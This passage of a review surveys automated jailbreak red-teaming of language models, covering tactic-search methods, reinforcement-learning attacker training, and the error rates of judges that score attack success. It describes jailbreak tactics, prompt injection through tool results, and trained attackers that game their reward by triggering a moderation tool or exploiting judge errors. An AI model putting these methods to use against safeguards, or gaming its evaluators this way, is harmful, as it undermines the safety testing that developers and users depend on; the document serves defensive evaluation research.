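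The attacker and summariser determine which tactics this method can find, and they missed some useful ones. When Liu and colleagues added seven tactics from published research, the success rate with the Llama attacker rose from 88.5% to 93.4% on GPT-4 Turbo and from 34.3% to 39.4% on Llama 2 7B. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a later attack that also extracts, stores and retrieves tactics.

### Auto-RT and STAR

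*Auto-RT* uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes tactics. The model doesn't choose from a list, so the search can cover any tactic it can learn to write. A second model applies each tactic to a request. If the tactic is too similar to earlier ones, or the finished prompt no longer has the same meaning as the request, the program applies a penalty and doesn't query the target. Successes are rare at first, so the program also tests each prompt on a weakened copy of the target. The tactic-writing model earns one point if only the copy fails and two if the target fails as well.

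The researchers tested how varied the tactics were by attacking a target model, defending it against the tactics they had found, and attacking it again. A search that finds only one effective tactic should do badly the second time. On Vicuna 7B, the average success rate of Auto-RT's best 100 tactics fell from 56.4% to 46.8%. For a simpler method, which trained the attacker to imitate its own successes, the rate fell from 36.9% to 5.2%. Other factors can also affect the results. Against R2D2, a model specially trained to resist attacks, Auto-RT's success rate rose from 12.5% to 41.8% after the defence.

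A separate team, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, found that 500 tactics from AutoDAN-Turbo were mostly variations on a few ideas. To get more variety, they work with a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A language model first writes 100 tactics. For each one, the program finds a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the model write that tactic when added to its activations. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the main directions c_i in which the 100 vectors differ. A new vector is

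v = m + Σ w_i c_i,

where m is the average of the original vectors and each w_i is a random weight, typically larger for directions in which the originals differ more. The program adds v to the model's activations, and the model writes a new tactic.

The 500 tactics from this process had an average distance in meaning of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for AutoDAN-Turbo's. A few, such as splitting up a request's grammar, were not among the original 100. The distances are between descriptions of tactics, so they don't measure how many of the tactics work.

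The original tactics determine which new ones the search can produce, because every new vector is a mixture of the original vectors. Using 20 originals instead of 100 reduced the average distance from 0.50 to 0.18 but barely changed the attack success rate (76% and 77%). A tester who looked only at the success rate would have missed the loss of variety.

STAR is unrelated to *STAR-Teaming* (Jung, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which chooses tactics using a network that links them to the target's replies.

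### Searching for categories of query

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, searches for general descriptions of queries, such as queries in Chinese about family roles, instead of single prompts. A language model writes many realistic queries that fit a description, the target model answers them, and another model scores how badly each answer breaks a principle such as "the assistant should not be sexist". The description's score combines the scores of its queries, so one unusual query can't make the description look important.

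The researchers find better descriptions in two ways. One uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes them. The other collects the worst individual queries, asks a language model what they have in common, and tests variations of the resulting description. Across seven models and 12 principles, both found worse failures than random sampling with the same number of queries. For example, questions about future technology were much more likely to draw claims that AI will rule humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for an ordered list.

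These queries are ordinary questions, not jailbreaks. The models that write the descriptions and queries learned from public collections of user queries, so the search mostly covers the kinds of queries real users write. A jailbreak tester could adapt the method to search over descriptions of tactics and score each one on many prompts, which would favour tactics that work in more than one wording.

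### Tactics outside the grid

The main objection to Rainbow Teaming is that it can't identify a tactic that its designers left out. Suppose the colour model always answers crossword clues, but the three-by-three grid has no column for them. If the language model happened to write a clue when asked for a hypothetical, the program would store it as a hypothetical, and the tester would misunderstand why it worked. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed in advance and suggest that future versions could discover them automatically.

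Open-ended methods can describe a new tactic, such as a crossword clue, if a user, an attacker model or a random mixture produces it. *AutoRISE* (2026) gives the search even more freedom by letting an AI agent rewrite the program that generates the attacks, including how it combines techniques. But these methods have no equivalent of a grid's empty or weak cells. Nothing in AutoDAN-Turbo's library showed that the seven published tactics were missing, whereas a grid with a column for each would have made the program try them.

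A tester can combine the two approaches by running an open-ended search and sorting its successful prompts into a grid by hand or with a classifier. Prompts that fit no column point to tactics the grid lacks. The tester can add a column for each new tactic and rerun the grid search to see whether it also works for other types of harm.

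## Training an attacker model by reinforcement learning

Most of the attackers described so far keep the same parameters throughout a search, which stores its findings in a prompt, an archive or a list of tactics. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write prompts like the ones that worked. Two common problems are that the attacker may keep repeating one successful prompt, or may never find a success to learn from.

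### From the judge's score to the attacker's parameters

Usually only the attacker learns. The target and the judge stay fixed, and the basic method needs nothing from the target except its replies. Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats these steps:

1. The attacker writes a group of prompts for the same request.
2. The target answers each prompt.
3. The judge scores each reply, and this score is the prompt's reward.
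4. The program compares each reward with the group's average.
5. It adjusts the attacker's parameters to make the better prompts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in step 4 gives each prompt an advantage,

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / s,

where R_i is the prompt's reward, R̄ is the group's average and s is its standard deviation. Suppose the attacker writes four prompts for the colour model and only one gets it to name a colour. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the successful prompt has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58.

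The training usually maximises

E[ J(r, q) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the judge's average score, as in the basic loop. The second is a penalty for drifting from π₀, the attacker before training. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(p | q) / π₀(p | q)) over the prompts the attacker now writes. If the attacker writes a certain prompt half the time and the starting model would have written it once in 1,000 tries, the logarithm is 6.2. With β = 0.05, the penalty lowers that prompt's reward by 0.31.

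The penalty keeps the prompts close to natural language and makes them become repetitive more slowly, but an attacker that stays too close to its starting model can't learn much. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) varied β in a small experiment with three training runs per setting. Without the penalty, two runs lost almost all the randomness in their prompts. With the largest penalty, two runs failed before reaching the real target.

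### Why success alone rewards repetition

Suppose an attacker knows three templates that work on the colour model. The greengrocer scene succeeds 90% of the time, a crossword clue 80% and a translation exercise 70%. The table compares three attackers that use these templates in different proportions. In the last column, each prompt also earns a novelty bonus of 0.3 times the share of the attacker's prompts that use a different template.

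| Greengrocer | Crossword | Translation | Average reward, success only | Average reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If only success is rewarded, the attacker gets the highest reward by always using the greengrocer template, which reveals only one of the three weaknesses to the developer. This is mode collapse. Even if all three templates worked equally well, the reward would not favour using more than one, and a lucky early run of successes could decide which one the attacker settled on. Perez and colleagues saw mode collapse in 2022, when their attacker put the word "invisible" into most of its questions.

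Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked an attacker's loss of variety over three training runs. The attacker, Qwen2.5 14B, was rewarded only for success. The target, the much smaller Phi-4-mini, was also trained between rounds, but Tava measured success against the original version. At each checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 behaviours, and Tava calculated the average distance in meaning between attacks on the same behaviour. After 24 updates, this distance was 61% to 63% of the untrained attacker's in all three runs, while the success rate on the first attempt had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

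The attacks didn't lose variety steadily. In two of the runs they at first became more varied, with ratios peaking at 1.41 and 1.66, and one run recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 before falling again. A tester who checks variety only once, early in training, could easily miss the problem. Tava decided when to stop partly based on interim results, which makes the final figures look a little more certain than they are, but the three runs agree closely.

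Variety and success don't always conflict. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the more successful trained attackers also tended to produce more varied attacks, though on average even the best produced slightly less varied attacks than the untrained model.

One way to avoid mode collapse is to change the training goal. In *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), the attacker learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of maximising the average reward. If the three templates above were the only possible prompts, it would use the greengrocer 37.5% of the time, the crossword 33.3% and the translation exercise 29.2%. Most other methods keep the usual goal and add a term to the reward.

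### Curiosity-driven red teaming

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, pay the attacker for prompts that differ from all its earlier ones. They add two kinds of term to the objective:

E[ J(r, q) − λ_E log π(p | q) + Σ λ_i B_i(p) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The term −λ_E log π(p | q) is an entropy bonus that is larger for prompts the attacker rarely writes. It makes the attacker more random, but a random attacker can still keep returning to the same few prompts. The novelty rewards B_i prevent this because they depend on a record of every prompt written during training. One reward falls as a new prompt shares more word sequences with earlier prompts, and the other falls as the new prompt gets closer to them in meaning. A prompt that received a large reward the first time therefore receives a smaller one each time the attacker repeats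 it.

The attacker was GPT-2, with only 137 million parameters. Hong and colleagues measured success as the share of replies that a hate speech classifier marked as toxic, including replies to every prompt generated during training. They measured diversity only among the successful prompts, using word overlap and difference in meaning. When the target's task was to continue a film review, the curious attacker succeeded as often as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were much more varied. When the targets were models trained to follow instructions, it did better on both measures, probably because exploring helped it find weaknesses that the ordinary attacker missed.

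Simpler remedies didn't work as well. Raising the sampling temperature made the prompts more varied, but much less than the novelty rewards did. A larger β also increased variety but reduced success. The entropy bonus alone had little effect.

The attacker also found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier labelled toxic from Llama 2 7B, which had produced no toxic replies in its developer's own test. In one published example, the attacker asks what it would be if it could be a doctor, and Llama 2 answers that a medical career isn't realistic for a language model. The classifier gave this reply a 94% probability of being toxic. The published prompts are harmless questions and the replies are confused or mildly rude, so they show odd behaviour in Llama 2 and errors by the classifier, but not jailbreaks.

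### Varied goals, then varied styles

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, divides the work into two steps. First, a language model produces thousands of different goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting a dataset of harmful requests. Each goal comes with its own criterion for the judge. For the colour model, one goal might be to name the colour of a plum, and the judge would answer "Does this text name the colour of a plum?" The attacker therefore has a varied set of goals when its training starts.

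The second step trains an attacker to achieve these goals. Beutel and colleagues noticed that attacks with different goals often followed the same pattern, such as a satirical newspaper column. They therefore let the attacker make five attempts in a row at each goal. The attacker sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked, and from the second attempt onwards its reward includes

1 − max sim(new attack, earlier attack),

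where sim measures similarity and the maximum is over all earlier attempts at the same goal.

A plain measure of similarity would mostly reflect the subject of the prompts. It would score two greengrocer scenes as different because one is about a banana and the other about a plum. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *CoFiBreak* on 50 harmful requests. Pairs of prompts with the same request and the same tactic had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the tactic reduced it only to 0.65, whereas changing the request reduced it to 0.35. To correct for this, Beutel and colleagues represent each prompt as a vector, find the directions that correspond to the goals, and remove them. Comparing what remains gives a rough measure of style, by which the two greengrocer scenes are almost the same.

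The program multiplies the rewards for success, style and staying close to an example of the goal, so a high score on one can't make up for a complete failure on another. It also penalises long prompts, because the attacker had learned to make its attacks look more varied by adding arbitrary text.

The researchers trained attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, then tested them on 654 goals not used in training, with ten attempts at each. They used OpenAI's moderation tool to determine which attempts succeeded. The table shows averages over three training runs, with success rates per attempt. Both diversity scores measure distance, so 0 means the attacks are identical.

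| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, single attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, five attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method's success rate is 17 percentage points lower than that of the pure success reward, but its attacks are far more varied. Its advantage over the curiosity method is less certain because success varied widely between the curiosity runs (a standard deviation of 42 points).

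A more serious weakness is that the attackers mostly ignored their goals. Half of the success reward came from the goal's criterion and half from the moderation tool, and the attacker learned to trigger the tool. By the goals' criteria, the full method succeeded in only 3% of attempts and the single-attempt version in 15%. The 79% therefore shows that the attacker could get GPT-4 Turbo to produce output that the tool flagged, but this output usually did not meet the goal.

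The method worked more as intended on a second task, in which the attacker hid instructions in the results of a software tool that GPT-4 Turbo was using. No general classifier can judge whether such an attack succeeds, so success was measured only by the goals' criteria. The full method succeeded in 35% of attempts, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker, and its style diversity was 0.62. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) suggests that stronger models will improve this kind of search by proposing better goals and judging the results more accurately.

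Diversity rewards can also hurt training. An attacker can earn them with unusual prompts that never work, and in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* adding a diversity reward improved some runs and caused others to fail completely. CoFiBreak reduces the first risk by rewarding diversity only when an attack is already effective. It rewards tactics that are rare within the group and wording that differs from earlier attacks. On three recent commercial targets, it found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful tactics as the strongest rival method. Song and colleagues counted these with a different list of tactics from the one used in training, so it is less likely that the attacker had simply learned to score well on the measure.

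### Jailbreak-R1's three stages

A new attacker may know too little about jailbreaks to explore usefully. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, train Qwen2.5 7B in three stages:

1. In the cold start, the model learns to imitate 2,000 attacks based on WildTeaming's prompts, each with a written plan.
2. In the warm-up, it writes attacks that the program never sends to the target. It earns a reward if the prompt still asks for the original request, and more if the prompt differs from others in its group.
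3. In the last stage, the target answers. A successful prompt earns one point plus the diversity reward, and a failed prompt earns nothing. The model trains against three weakened versions of the target in turn, from the weakest to the strongest.

On HarmBench, the trained attacker, Jailbreak-R1, succeeded on an average of 65.2% of behaviours across eight targets, compared with 52.3% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Its success rate ranged from 36% on Claude 3.5 to 89.5% on Vicuna 7B. It also had the highest diversity score on every target, between 0.96 and 0.99 on a scale that combines wording and meaning.

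Much of the variety came from the imitated attacks. Without the cold start, the diversity scores were between 0.84 and 0.88 and average success was 55.9%. Reinforcement learning tended to make the attacks more successful but less varied, so an attacker trained this way still depends on tactics people supplied, much as GPTFuzzer depends on its seeds.

The success rates are hard to reproduce under other conditions. Guo and colleagues report 58.5% on Llama 3 8B. When Hu and colleagues tested the released attacker on the same target in the Red-TTT study, it succeeded on 6% of behaviours with one attempt each and on 64.5% with 120 attempts each. The two studies also define success differently, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole gap.

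### When the target refuses everything

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of prompts. If the target refuses every prompt in a group, all the rewards and advantages are zero, so the attacker learns nothing useful from that group. If one prompt in 1,000 succeeds and the attacker writes 64 at a time, about 94% of the groups will contain no success. This sparse reward problem is worst for the best-defended targets, which are the ones a tester most needs to examine. It eases as the attacker improves. In Tava's runs, the share of groups that contained both successes and failures rose from 39% to 89%.

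Long conversations make the problem worse, because it may not be clear until the end whether an attack worked. In *There are Levels to It*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) split the attacker into one model that chooses an approach for the next message and another that writes it. They train the first to favor approaches that improve results several messages later. To train the second, they mask parts of the message and measure how much the score changes, so that the words that affected it get the credit.

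Another remedy is to train the attacker against a more compliant version of the target, as Jailbreak-R1 does. The attacker then succeeds early in training, but prompts that work on this version may not work on the original. The propensity bound and Curriculum of Models address this problem in different ways.

The propensity bound, from the research organisation Transluce, takes replies from the compliant version and asks how likely the original target would have been to give them. It uses a general inequality. If M is the original target and M′ the compliant version, then in its simplest form

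log E[ J(r) ] ≥ E′[ log J(r) + log M(r | p) − log M′(r | p) ],

where E averages over replies from M and E′ over replies from M′. The left side is what the tester cares about, the original target's average score, but it is almost impossible to estimate when successes are very rare. The right side is never larger, and the tester can estimate it from replies that M′ gives often. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce speaker describes the result as a smoother reward for rare behaviours.

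Suppose M′ answers a prompt with "The banana is yellow" half the time, while the original colour model would do so once in 1,000 tries. The correction for this reply is ln(0.001 / 0.5), or about −6.2. If the attacker rewrites the prompt and the original model's chance of giving this reply rises to one in 100, the correction becomes −3.9. This raises the reward even though the tester may not yet have seen the original model name a colour.

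Curriculum of Models, by Burzyński and colleagues, uses the judge's score directly but changes the target during training. The attacker first trains against a version of the target that rarely refuses. Whenever the average score for a group of prompts reaches a threshold, training moves to a slightly less compliant version, until it reaches the original. The score drops after each move, then recovers if the step is small enough. All three test runs failed on the original target when there were only two steps between it and the most compliant version, but scores were consistently high with five or ten steps.

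### A split result

Burzyński and colleagues compared the two methods with each other and with direct training on the original target, using requests about weapons, explosives and illegal drugs. The attacker was Qwen3.5 9B and the targets were two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They trained each attacker three times, then measured its success rate per attempt on the original target, using 256 prompts per behaviour. An attempt counted as a success only if the reply met every criterion of a strict rubric.

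In the first experiment, each attacker was trained on a single behaviour. The researchers chose behaviours on which thousands of earlier attempts had all failed, and tested Gemma both with and without reasoning. The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12 combinations of behaviour and target. Its averages ranged from 26% to 61% on gpt-oss-120b and from under 1% to 50% on Gemma, with some runs producing no successful attacks. Direct training and the propensity bound failed in almost all combinations.

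In the second experiment, the researchers trained each attacker on eight behaviours together and also tested it on 39 others. The table shows average success rates per attempt on these held-out behaviours.

| Target | Direct training | Curriculum of Models | Propensity bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.0% | 44.2% | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 54.3% | 62.8% |

Here the propensity bound did best on both targets. It also did best on the eight training behaviours, so the number of behaviours in training seems to matter more than whether the attacker trained on the behaviours it is tested on. On gpt-oss-120b, direct training did about as well as the curriculum, perhaps because the attacker learned enough from the easier of the eight behaviours to make progress on the harder ones.

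Nobody has fully explained why the propensity bound failed on single behaviours. The attackers often kept refusing to write attacks. When the researchers removed these refusals in one setting, only one run in three succeeded, and quadrupling the group size didn't help. The comparison used three runs per method and one attacker model, so a different implementation might change the ranking. The judge may also be unreliable, since other judge models agreed with its pass or fail verdicts only 78% to 90% of the time.

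Neither method makes the attacks much more varied. Burzyński and colleagues found that attackers from separate curriculum runs arrived at similar strategies, even for different requests. Both methods also need a modified copy of the target, so they suit developers and testers of open-weight models. An outside tester of a closed model would have to train on a stand-in, which can work well. Song and colleagues trained CoFiBreak against Llama 3.1 8B, and with ten attempts per request it succeeded on 71% of AdvBench requests against Claude Opus 4.6.

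### Learning during the attack

All these attackers finish training before the test begins. Red-TTT, by Hu and colleagues (not the team behind Jailbreak-Zero), trains its attacker during the attack. It divides the 120 prompts for each behaviour into rounds and updates the attacker after each round. It resets the attacker to its starting state before the next behaviour.

An attack on one behaviour needs only one success, so the method cares about its best prompt and not the average. It replaces the usual advantage with

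A_i = w_i − 1/n, where w_i = e^(bR_i) / Σ e^(bR_j).

Here n is the number of prompts and b controls how strongly the update favours the best ones. Suppose four prompts have rewards of 0, 0, 2 and 3. The usual rule gives the last two positive advantages (0.58 and 1.35) and makes both more likely. With b = 2, the new rule gives them −0.13 and 0.63, so only the best prompt becomes more likely. The value of b rises each round, which lets the attacker explore at first. The program also keeps the best earlier prompts and includes them in later updates. To avoid a sparse reward, it gives partial credit for replies that are specific or engage with the request, if the prompt stays on topic.

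Across 12 combinations of target and starting attacker, Red-TTT had an average success rate of 72.4%, against 55.9% for a fixed attacker with the same budget. The gain in each combination was between 9 and 23 percentage points. Red-TTT also succeeded on 23% to 69% of the behaviours on which the fixed attacker had failed. In one combination, the fixed attacker needed about 17 times as many prompts to match Red-TTT's success rate. PAIR and TAP did much worse than either with the same budget, which suggests that updating a small attacker's parameters (here Qwen2.5 7B) improves it more than including its failures in its prompt.

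Red-TTT's gain depends heavily on its setup. On Llama 3 8B, one version succeeded on 66% of behaviours, compared with 49% for the fixed attacker, but the rate fell to between 46% and 56% when Hu and colleagues changed one component at a time. They also had to drop the penalty for drifting from the starting model, because with it the attacker never turned a failing behaviour into a success. The constant resets limit the damage from drift but also prevent Red-TTT from learning anything reusable. Like PAIR, it produces one prompt per behaviour, not a template.

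### Training an attacker or prompting a stronger model

A tester can avoid training by instructing a capable model to act as the attacker, as Hagendorff and colleagues did successfully with reasoning models. The tester can then switch to a stronger attacker whenever a better model comes out, whereas a trained attacker may need retraining. Training also needs more expertise and a good judge, and it can fail. Burzyński and colleagues spent about $50 per run for a single behaviour and $200 per run for several, and a tester should plan for at least three runs because the results vary so much.

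Once trained, however, a small attacker is fast and inexpensive to run. Song and colleagues found that attackers running on their own hardware took 0.03 to 0.21 seconds to write an attack, while two methods that prompt a model repeatedly took 2.6 to 3.6 seconds. Writing 100,000 attacks would take about three hours at 0.1 seconds each and more than three days at 3 seconds each. If a prompted attack costs one cent and running a trained attacker costs almost nothing, a $200 training run pays for itself after 20,000 attacks, assuming that both kinds of attack succeed equally often.

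Prompting is therefore the better first choice for a tester who wants to know whether a target can fail, or who tests many targets once. Training makes more sense for a developer who attacks successive versions of the same model, needs a very large number of attacks, or has found that prompted attackers refuse or fail. Even then, the trained attacker can become outdated or too specialised. When Guo and colleagues gave Jailbreak-R1 extra training against Llama 2 7B, its success rate on that model rose by 3.8%, but its success rate on Llama 3 8B fell by 4.3%.

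## Judging whether an attack succeeded

A search keeps and refines the templates its judge scores highly, so the judge affects which templates the tester finds as well as the success rate. Judges can also disagree widely. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight judge models the same instructions and the same 900 replies that Qwen2.5 7B had given to attack prompts. The share they classed as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

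### Refusing, answering and helping

"Success" can mean that the target didn't refuse, that it answered the request, or that its answer would help someone do harm. The table applies these standards to four possible replies from the colour model to a question about a ripe banana.

| Reply | Didn't refuse | Answered on topic | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises and declines | No | No | No |
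| Describes how bananas grow | Yes | No | No |
| "It is blue" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "It is yellow" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts replies into five categories: refusals and irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful answers. The choice of standard greatly affects how many attacks count as successful. In Bin Safi's experiment, even the judge that found the most compliance classed only about 40% of the non-refusals as compliance.

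The right standard depends on the purpose of the test. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counts an attack as successful if the target clearly attempts the behaviour, even if the code it writes doesn't work. Otherwise a weak model would look safe just because it is bad at programming. This standard suits a developer testing whether safety training works, but someone estimating the danger to the public also needs to know whether the answers are useful. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model should refuse some requests, such as those for sexual material involving children, however poor its answer would be. For these requests, the model fails if it does anything except refuse.

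### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches each reply for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and counts any reply without one as a success. Mazeika and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on about 600 replies, and a keyword judge matched the labels only 69.9% of the time. This kind of judge counts nonsense as a success if it contains no refusal phrase, and counts a reply that opens with a refusal and then complies as a failure. On a separate set of such replies, it was right 45.2% of the time. The success rate it measured also changed by up to 30% depending on the maximum length of the target model's replies.

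A trained classifier learns from labelled replies. It takes little compute to run and doesn't change unless the tester retrains it, but it can fail on replies unlike its training data. GPTFuzzer's classifier agreed with people 75.4% of the time, but was right on only 35.2% of harmful replies that had nothing to do with the request. Llama Guard agreed with people 66.9% of the time. *MultiBreak* (2026), a later comparison, found that Llama Guard flagged many harmless answers as unsafe.

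HarmBench's classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned on labels from GPT-4. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers collected at least 10,000 new replies, labeled them with both models, and added the replies that got different labels to the training data. The final classifier matched human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4 with PAIR's judging instructions.

A prompted judge is a general language model that receives the request, the reply and a set of scoring rules. The tester can change the rules without training a model. Prompted judges tend to overrate replies that promise help but don't provide it. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) gives the example of a reply that announces a step-by-step guide and then stops.

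Small prompted judges can make the opposite mistake and miss successful attacks. Bin Safi also tested judges on 900 replies from Gemma 3 12B, of which Gemini 2.5 Flash classed 128 as compliance. Llama 3.1 8B classed none as compliance. The two judges still agreed on 78.0% of the replies, because most were plain refusals. Llama put most of the 128 in the "evasive" class, whose definition mentions fiction and role-play. When the attack used a fictional story, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B missed every reply that Gemini classed as compliance. A template search with such a judge could therefore discard its best role-play templates. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many replies the judge put in each class, since a nearly empty class would have revealed the problem immediately.

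Human experts can tell whether an answer would work, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree about borderline replies. Two people who rated the same replies in Bin Safi's study agreed on 85.0% of those from Qwen and 78.9% of those from Gemma. People without specialist knowledge can usually recognise a refusal, but may not notice that a technical answer is wrong.

### Jailbreaks that get poor answers

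In 2024, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic had succeeded on GPT-4 43% of the time. They found that the full replies were mostly vague or incoherent. They then developed StrongREJECT, which scores a reply as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A judge model sets "refused" to 0 or 1 and grades how specific and how convincing the reply is. The program converts these two grades to a scale from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse but contains nothing specific or convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal.

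To test automated scoring methods, people graded 1,361 replies, mostly to prompts from 17 jailbreak methods. On the same scale, scores based on refusal keywords were on average 0.48 higher than the human grades, and scores from PAIR's judge were 0.15 higher. The average scores from StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier were both within about 0.01 of the human average, while those from OpenAI's moderation tool were 0.16 below it.

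Souly and colleagues then ran 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Most produced poor answers and scored much lower than the original papers had reported. The models were still easy to break for an attacker willing to try every jailbreak, since picking the best one for each request gave an average score of at least 0.95 on every model.

One reason for the poor answers is that jailbreaks can make a model less capable. The researchers tried the same jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to answer everything, which therefore didn't need a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to get the worst answers from Dolphin. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions. These models are old, and newer ones may handle strange formats better, which would make the same jailbreaks more dangerous.

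### Checking whether the answer is correct

StrongREJECT rewards convincing answers, but a convincing answer can be false. Wu and colleagues' evaluator, SEAV, requires an answer to be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to act on. It works in four steps:

1. A language model divides the reply into separate steps.
2. It searches the web for evidence that each step is correct and relevant.
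3. It shuffles the steps, works out which ones depend on others, and checks whether the original order respects these dependencies.
4. It combines the results into a score from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.25 counts as a success.

The researchers first tested SEAV on 154 replies in which models had deliberately given false answers that looked harmful. StrongREJECT wrongly labelled 95.5% of these as successful attacks, a plain prompted judge 57.8% and SEAV 42.2%. With a different judge model and search service, SEAV's error rate fell to 18.2%, so its accuracy depends heavily on these choices.

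Another test used 137 harmless how-to guides to check whether evaluators notice steps in an impossible order. When the steps were scrambled, SEAV rejected 61.0% of the guides it had accepted in their original order, and StrongREJECT rejected 1.5% of those it had accepted. SEAV had no such advantage on 262 ordinary jailbreak replies with human labels. Both evaluators found nearly all the successes, and about 85% of the replies they flagged were actual successes.

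Finally, Wu and colleagues applied SEAV to multi-step replies that four existing datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks.

| Dataset | Original successes | Successes according to SEAV | Reclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 77 | 0% |
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 25 | 51.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 68 | 53 | 22.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 32 | 34.7% |

Altogether, SEAV rejected 58 of the 245 replies, or 24%. Nobody checked these cases independently, so SEAV's disagreements with the old labels are not proven errors. The samples are also too small to correct published success rates precisely. The researchers found that SEAV was sometimes too lenient as well, accepting instructions as vague as "drill a hole".

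Checking 1,000 replies with SEAV costs about $200. A tester could save money by running it only on replies that a cheaper judge has flagged, though Wu and colleagues haven't tested this.

### How small errors distort a success rate

Suppose 2% of attempts succeed, and the judge flags 95% of the successes and wrongly flags 3% of the failures. In 1,000 attempts, it would flag 19 of the 20 successes and about 29 of the 980 failures. The reported success rate would be 4.8%, more than twice the true rate, and only about 39% of the flagged replies would be real successes.

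A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Let r be the reported rate, s the share of successes that the judge catches and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend is then

true rate = (r − f) / (s − f).

In the example, this gives (0.0484 − 0.03) / (0.95 − 0.03) = 0.02. This judge would overestimate true success rates below 37.5% and underestimate those above it. Judge errors therefore distort results most in tests of well-defended models, where real successes are rare.

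*ATTCK-R* (2026) compared the verdicts of a judge model, gpt-oss-20b, with the labels that two doctoral students in cybersecurity gave to 300 conversations. The judge marked about 12% of failed attacks as successes and missed about 15% of successful ones. If 2% of attacks succeeded, the judge would report a success rate of about 13.5%, and only about one in eight of the successes it reported would be real.

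The correction needs a sample of human-labelled replies that includes both successes and failures. For a judge that wrongly flags 30% of failures, misses 10% of successes and reports a rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that it takes about 200 labels to estimate the true rate to within roughly five percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable with a weak judge, because s and f are close together and the formula divides by a number near zero.

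Repeated attempts make false flags much more harmful. Suppose an attacker makes 50 attempts on each behaviour, and the target never fails. With the 3% error rate from the first example, the chance that the judge records at least one success is

1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 78%.

In a test of 100 behaviours, the tester would report that about 78 had been broken, assuming the judge's errors are independent. The figure would be lower if the judge tends to make the same mistake on all replies to one behaviour.

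*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human ratings for 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT's small trained classifier had flagged, and people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a prompt and samples up to 10,000 replies, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false flags.

The paper concludes that judges are only slightly better than a coin flip. However, its test covered only replies that one judge had already flagged, which excludes most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. Accuracy across all replies should be much higher. The paper's advice to collect several flagged replies for each behaviour, instead of stopping at the first, is still useful.

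### Attackers that exploit the judge's mistakes

Suppose the judge for the colour model only looks for colour words. If the target mentions an orange in a list of fruit, the judge records a success. An attacker that learns from this judge will start asking about fruit bowls, because the score doesn't distinguish a real failure by the target from a mistake by the judge. The better the target's defences, the more likely it is that exploiting the judge's errors is the easiest way to get a high score. OpenAI's trained attacker did something similar when it learned to trigger a moderation tool while mostly ignoring its assigned goals.

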